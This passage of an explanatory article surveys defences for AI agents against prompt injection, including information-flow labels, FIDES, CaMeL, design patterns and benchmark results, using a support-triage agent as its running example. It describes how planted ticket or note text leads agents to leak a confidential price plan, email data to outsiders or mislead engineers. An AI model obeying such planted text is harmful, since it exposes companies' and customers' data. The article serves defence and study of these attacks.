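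Companies also need to know how agents normally behave before they can detect unusual behaviour. The SANS and Amazon guide advises them to monitor their riskiest agents first and to collect at least 30 days of activity before tuning any alerts, because systems built around human behaviour are unreliable for agents. Pogorelec notes that the riskiest agents are already running during those 30 days.

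## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Most of the ways a triage agent can combine tickets, Confluence pages and comments are harmless. For example, the agent can quote an internal page in a note that only support staff see, or ask a customer for a log file. Others are harmful, such as when a customer's ticket leads the agent to a confidential price plan and the agent quotes the plan in its reply to that customer. Fixed permissions cannot block only the harmful replies, because they stay the same whatever the agent has read. An administrator who relies on them can only allow the reply tool or remove it.

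In taint tracking, software outside the model marks each piece of data by its origin, copies the mark to anything derived from it, and checks the marks before each tool call, so the rules for a call depend on the data it uses. Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, is the broader name for systems that label data and restrict where it may go.

### Two labels and two checks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Microsoft team applied the idea to agents. Every piece of data has a trust label and a secrecy label. Data is untrusted if an outsider could have written it, and trusted otherwise. The secrecy label can list the people who may read the data.

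When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. Trusted text combined with untrusted text is untrusted. If the people in S₁ may read one source and the people in S₂ may read the other, only the people in both groups, S₁ ∩ S₂, may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an assistant to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex unpublished sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. After the assistant reads both messages, its text has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, because only Alex is allowed to read both. The assistant therefore may not send the text to Marco without asking.

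No reliable method can tell which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, so the system gives the answer the combined label of the whole context. This is cautious, but it covers paraphrases. The guard that Li and colleagues tried would miss those because it looked for marked secrets. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a similar method to catch paraphrases and coded references. It gives the program that checks outgoing text a list of every record that may have influenced that text.

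Before a tool call runs, the system makes two checks:

- **Action check:** a call with consequences may run only if trusted data determined the tool and its arguments.
- **Reader check:** a call that sends data to the people in R may run only if R ⊆ S, where S is the list of people who may read the data.

Neither check relies on the model to recognise an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the ticket.

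### The triage ticket, call by call

Suppose the company blocks any call that fails the reader check, and asks the engineer to approve a call that fails only the action check. Searching and reading inside the company count as harmless. All support staff may read the page on failed exports, but only the engineer and the sales team may read the price plan. For an ordinary agent with everything in one context, the rules then give these results:

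| Tool call | Trust label before the call | Who may read the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Trusted | Anyone | Allowed |
| Search Confluence | Untrusted | Customer and support staff | Allowed |
| Read the page on failed exports | Untrusted | Customer and support staff | Allowed |
| Leave an internal note | Untrusted | Support staff | Sent for approval |
| Reply to the customer | Untrusted | Support staff | Blocked |
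| Read the price plan, as the hostile ticket asks | Untrusted | Support staff | Allowed |
| Reply to the customer, or leave a note, after reading the plan | Untrusted | The engineer | Blocked |
| Open an address on the attacker's server | Untrusted | The engineer | Blocked |

The agent can still read the price plan, but it can no longer send the text to anyone who lacks access to the plan. In the ordinary run, the engineer approves one call instead of every search.

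The drawback, shown in the fifth row, is that an honest reply to the customer is also blocked. The labels record that the agent has read an internal page, not whether the reply reveals anything from it. The company could fix this by marking its support procedures as suitable for customers. A reply based on the exports page would then need only the engineer's approval, while one written after reading the price plan would still be blocked. Removing the reply tool would have blocked both replies.

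Costa and colleagues also describe a looser check for messages, in which the decision to send and the choice of recipient must be trusted but the text need not be. Under that rule, the agent could leave its note without approval if the engineer had asked for one on that ticket and the system had committed to this step before the agent read the ticket. CaMeL and FIDES are two ways to separate such decisions from the untrusted text.

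### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", comes from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a design with two models that Willison proposed in 2023. Following the explanation by Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it would handle the triage task like this:

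1. A planning model receives the engineer's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the ticket, extract a search phrase, search Confluence, open the best match, draft a comment and post it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, and the planning model never sees their contents.
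3. When the program needs something from the ticket, such as the search phrase, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This is the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter records where each variable came from and who may read it. These records are the "capabilities" in the name.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant security policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor to CaMeL, each policy is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny".

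Planted text cannot add a step, because the planning model finished the program before anything read the ticket. But an attacker may not need to add one. A hostile ticket could make the quarantined model return "price plan" as the search phrase. The interpreter would then open the price plan, the quarantined model would quote it in the comment, and the unchanged program would post it.

The DeepMind team had found the same weakness in Willison's earlier design. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes changes the address, so the assistant uses the right tool to send the right document to the wrong person. Without policies, CaMeL protects the plan but not the data passing through it. Policies can stop this attack because the interpreter records that the address came from untrusted notes. In the triage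 run, it would record that the comment came partly from the price plan.

### FIDES: reading only what the next step needs

A complete plan is hard to write when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the last result:

1. Each tool labels the data it returns, field by field. A ticket's number might be trusted and its description untrusted.
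2. If showing a field to the planning model would make the context's label stricter, FIDES puts the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no.
4. The planning model can open a variable if it must, but the context then takes on the variable's label.
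5. A policy engine checks the labels before each tool call.

The fixed format in step 3 cannot carry an instruction, since even a choice among eight categories conveys only three bits. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can accept a category from an untrusted ticket but reject free text.

For triage, the quarantined model could classify the ticket as an export problem. The planning model would then search for the export procedure and link to it in an internal note, without reading the customer's words. The attacker could cause a wrong classification but could not direct the agent to the price plan.

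FIDES controls where data goes, but an outsider can still infer some information from the agent's behaviour. If an agent reads a secret page and then decides whether to send a prepared public message, anyone who sees the message learns something about the page, even if the message contains none of its text. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking such leaks would make many tasks impossible. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a stronger guarantee, warns that attackers can leak data efficiently this way.

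### Security and lost usefulness

The main test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack settings. Researchers plant instructions in the data to see whether the agent follows them. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, later ran CaMeL and another system, Progent, on the full benchmark.

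| Test | Protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | None | 152 | 84% |
| Costa and colleagues | Label checks on an ordinary agent | 0 | 42% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 24 of 629 | 61% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 61% |

(The percentages for Costa and colleagues are averages of the four settings, and their attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged.)

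FIDES and CaMeL stopped every attack, but with major drawbacks. The two tests are not directly comparable, and the second was run by the developers of one of the systems it tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) also found that attacks on CaMeL rarely succeeded with newer models.

The zeros for FIDES depend partly on how the team chose the labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing which attacks will come.

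More capable models lose less task performance with these defenses. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, compared with 8 points more with GPT-4o. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in teams of agents doing multi-step professional work. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

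Peters-Gill and colleagues also split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. The average success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. The team had configured no policies, so this result shows how well CaMeL protects its plan. It is little evidence of how well CaMeL would stop an attack like the one on the price plan, which leaves CaMeL's own plan unchanged.

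### Simpler designs for triage and wiki search

A company may not need a general system if its agent has one job. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that share one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. CaMeL is an example of one design, and Willison's pair of models is another. The other four suit particular parts of support work:

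| Design | Possible use | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Send a ticket to the exports, billing or sign-in team | Send it to the wrong team |
| Plan then execute: the model fixes its tool calls before it reads any results | Read a ticket, search Confluence and leave a note | Change the search and the wording of the note |
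| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Find the wiki pages about failed exports | Get its own page wrongly included or left out |
| Context minimisation: the system removes the outsider's words once they have produced a query | Answer from a Confluence page without the ticket in the context | Influence which page the agent uses |

For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation. The action selector also suits the first stage of triage, because sending a ticket to the wrong queue is inconvenient but doesn't leak data.

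Map-reduce suits wiki search better. A separate model answers yes or no for each page, so text planted in one page cannot affect the judgement of another. The search should then give the engineer links to the matching pages. If another model with tools read them all to write a summary, the planted text would enter its context.

### Filters and training against a persistent attacker

Most other defences try to make the model ignore planted text or to detect the text first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences, including some designed to stop jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

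The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed set of attacks, or with automated methods not designed for the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposes some text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write a better version.

Against most of the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time:

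- **Prompting.** Spotlighting, the method in Microsoft's Azure DevOps server, and a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
- **Training.** For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- **Filters.** Three of four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the best failed 71% of the time.
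- **Hidden tests.** MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

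Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also point out that training has produced real robustness in image recognition when developers generate new attacks throughout. Model developers now have their own automated attack systems, but these keep getting past the models' defences. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system, GPT-Red, consistently did so against GPT-5.5. Yet in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 fixed attacks without CaMeL. A perfect score on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

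The same caution applies to the AgentDojo results for CaMeL and FIDES. Nasr and colleagues did not test either system, and five of them had also worked on CaMeL. The main argument for both systems is their design, which treats an untrusted ticket as untrusted however it is worded. An adaptive attacker would instead look for mislabeled data, a missing policy, or a place where the label is lost.

### When the ticket contains the task

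Suppose a customer files a ticket asking support to restart an export job, and the engineer tells the agent to carry out the request. The action check blocks the restart because the choice of action came from untrusted text, even though the engineer wanted the job restarted.

Many of FIDES's failures in the banking tests were of this kind, because the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. The data determined the necessary steps in 43.8% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. The effect on a company therefore depends heavily on what its agents do.

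One solution is to limit the actions a ticket can trigger to a short list, such as restarting a job, resending a file or asking for a log. The company must then be willing to let any customer trigger any of them. The actions' arguments also need protection, because an attacker could change which job is restarted. *ToolFence* (2026) addresses this by checking where each sensitive argument came from.

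A list is less practical for a coding agent that fixes whatever fault a ticket describes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests trusting some outside content more if its origin is certain, such as signed documentation or a change from a known maintainer. This could help the agent follow a supplier's manual, but it would not help with a bug report from a stranger.

### Labels that disappear in a wiki page

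Labels work only if they stay with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that data can easily lose its labels, even within one task. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One read a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator instructed the other two. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing job applicants.

The orchestrator's planning model never saw the text planted in the database, but the orchestrator's program copied that text into the request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it emailed the summary to an outsider as well as sending it to Julie. The team calls this "boundary laundering".

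Its solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the 949 attacks then succeeded against any of the five models. In the test of professional work, the extra protection lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

A wiki page is harder to protect. If the triage agent copies a hostile passage into Confluence, the label is lost unless Confluence stores it with the passage. *Language-Based Agent Control* prevents this with a rule that an agent cannot write to a place that requires more trust than its context has. Under that rule, the triage agent would need someone's approval to update the page.

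If a company instead treated every page edited by an agent as untrusted, most of the wiki would eventually become untrusted, because agents would use those pages to write others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion". The action check would then send almost every change for approval, which would bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

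### The work of writing rules

Someone also has to decide which data to trust and what each tool may do with it. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence to offer strong guarantees, but was "deeply nervous" about requiring users to think about security policies.

Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For each tool, a developer must describe the structure of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. MCP Atlassian has 93 tools, so it would need 279 of these items. Microsoft suggests that general descriptions of tools, such as "read-only", could supply simpler defaults.

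Labelling mistakes can be hard to notice. Microsoft's software for building agents treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so the data passes both checks. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) asks developers whether the default should be stricter. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, because a forgotten label would then cause an unnecessary approval request instead of a leak.

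Simple rules for labeling data can also be wrong. GitHub's MCP server can label everything in a private repository as trusted. In Jira, the same rule would label customers' emails as trusted once they were copied into a private project, even though strangers wrote them.

### False statements without instructions

An attacker can do harm without giving the agent any instruction. Suppose an attacker files a ticket saying that exports fail because of a certificate check, and that another customer solved the problem by turning the check off. The agent accurately summarises the ticket in an internal note, using only the tools it should and revealing no secrets to the wrong person. An engineer who believes the note may then turn off a security feature.

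Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the plan in advance does not stop planted text from changing the contents of a message. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes an assistant produce an empty summary. The company could require every note to contain only trusted text, but then the agent could not tell staff anything a customer had written.

Showing the label to the reader would be more useful. A note could state that its explanation comes from the customer and that no internal page supports it. Microsoft similarly proposes highlighting the origin of untrusted data in approval requests. The engineer would still have to judge whether the explanation was true.

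### Products that use these methods

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In Microsoft's example, an agent triages GitHub issues, and a stranger files one with instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but its context then becomes private. Because the comment tool accepts only public data, FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. A separate rule prevents the agent from changing files after it has read the issue.

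The example is less clear about whether the software prevents harm that involves no secrets. Microsoft first writes that the agent cannot comment while any untrusted text is in its context, but in the detailed run the software blocks the comment because the data is private. If the software checks comments only for private data, a stranger could still make the agent post something false.

GitHub's MCP server can also label its results if the user turns the feature on. It then labels data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and data from private repositories as private and trusted. A policy that stops an agent from posting publicly after it has read both kinds would block Invariant's attack on GitHub. GitHub's Copilot CLI has an experimental setting that enforces such policies, though only for some of the GitHub server's tools. Microsoft says that GitHub's agentic workflows, which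 run agents automatically in a repository, enforce similar rules.

A company could, in principle, put Microsoft's gateway in front of a Jira and Confluence server. It would have to supply the labels and policies itself, starting with labels that show which tickets, pages and comments an outsider could have written.
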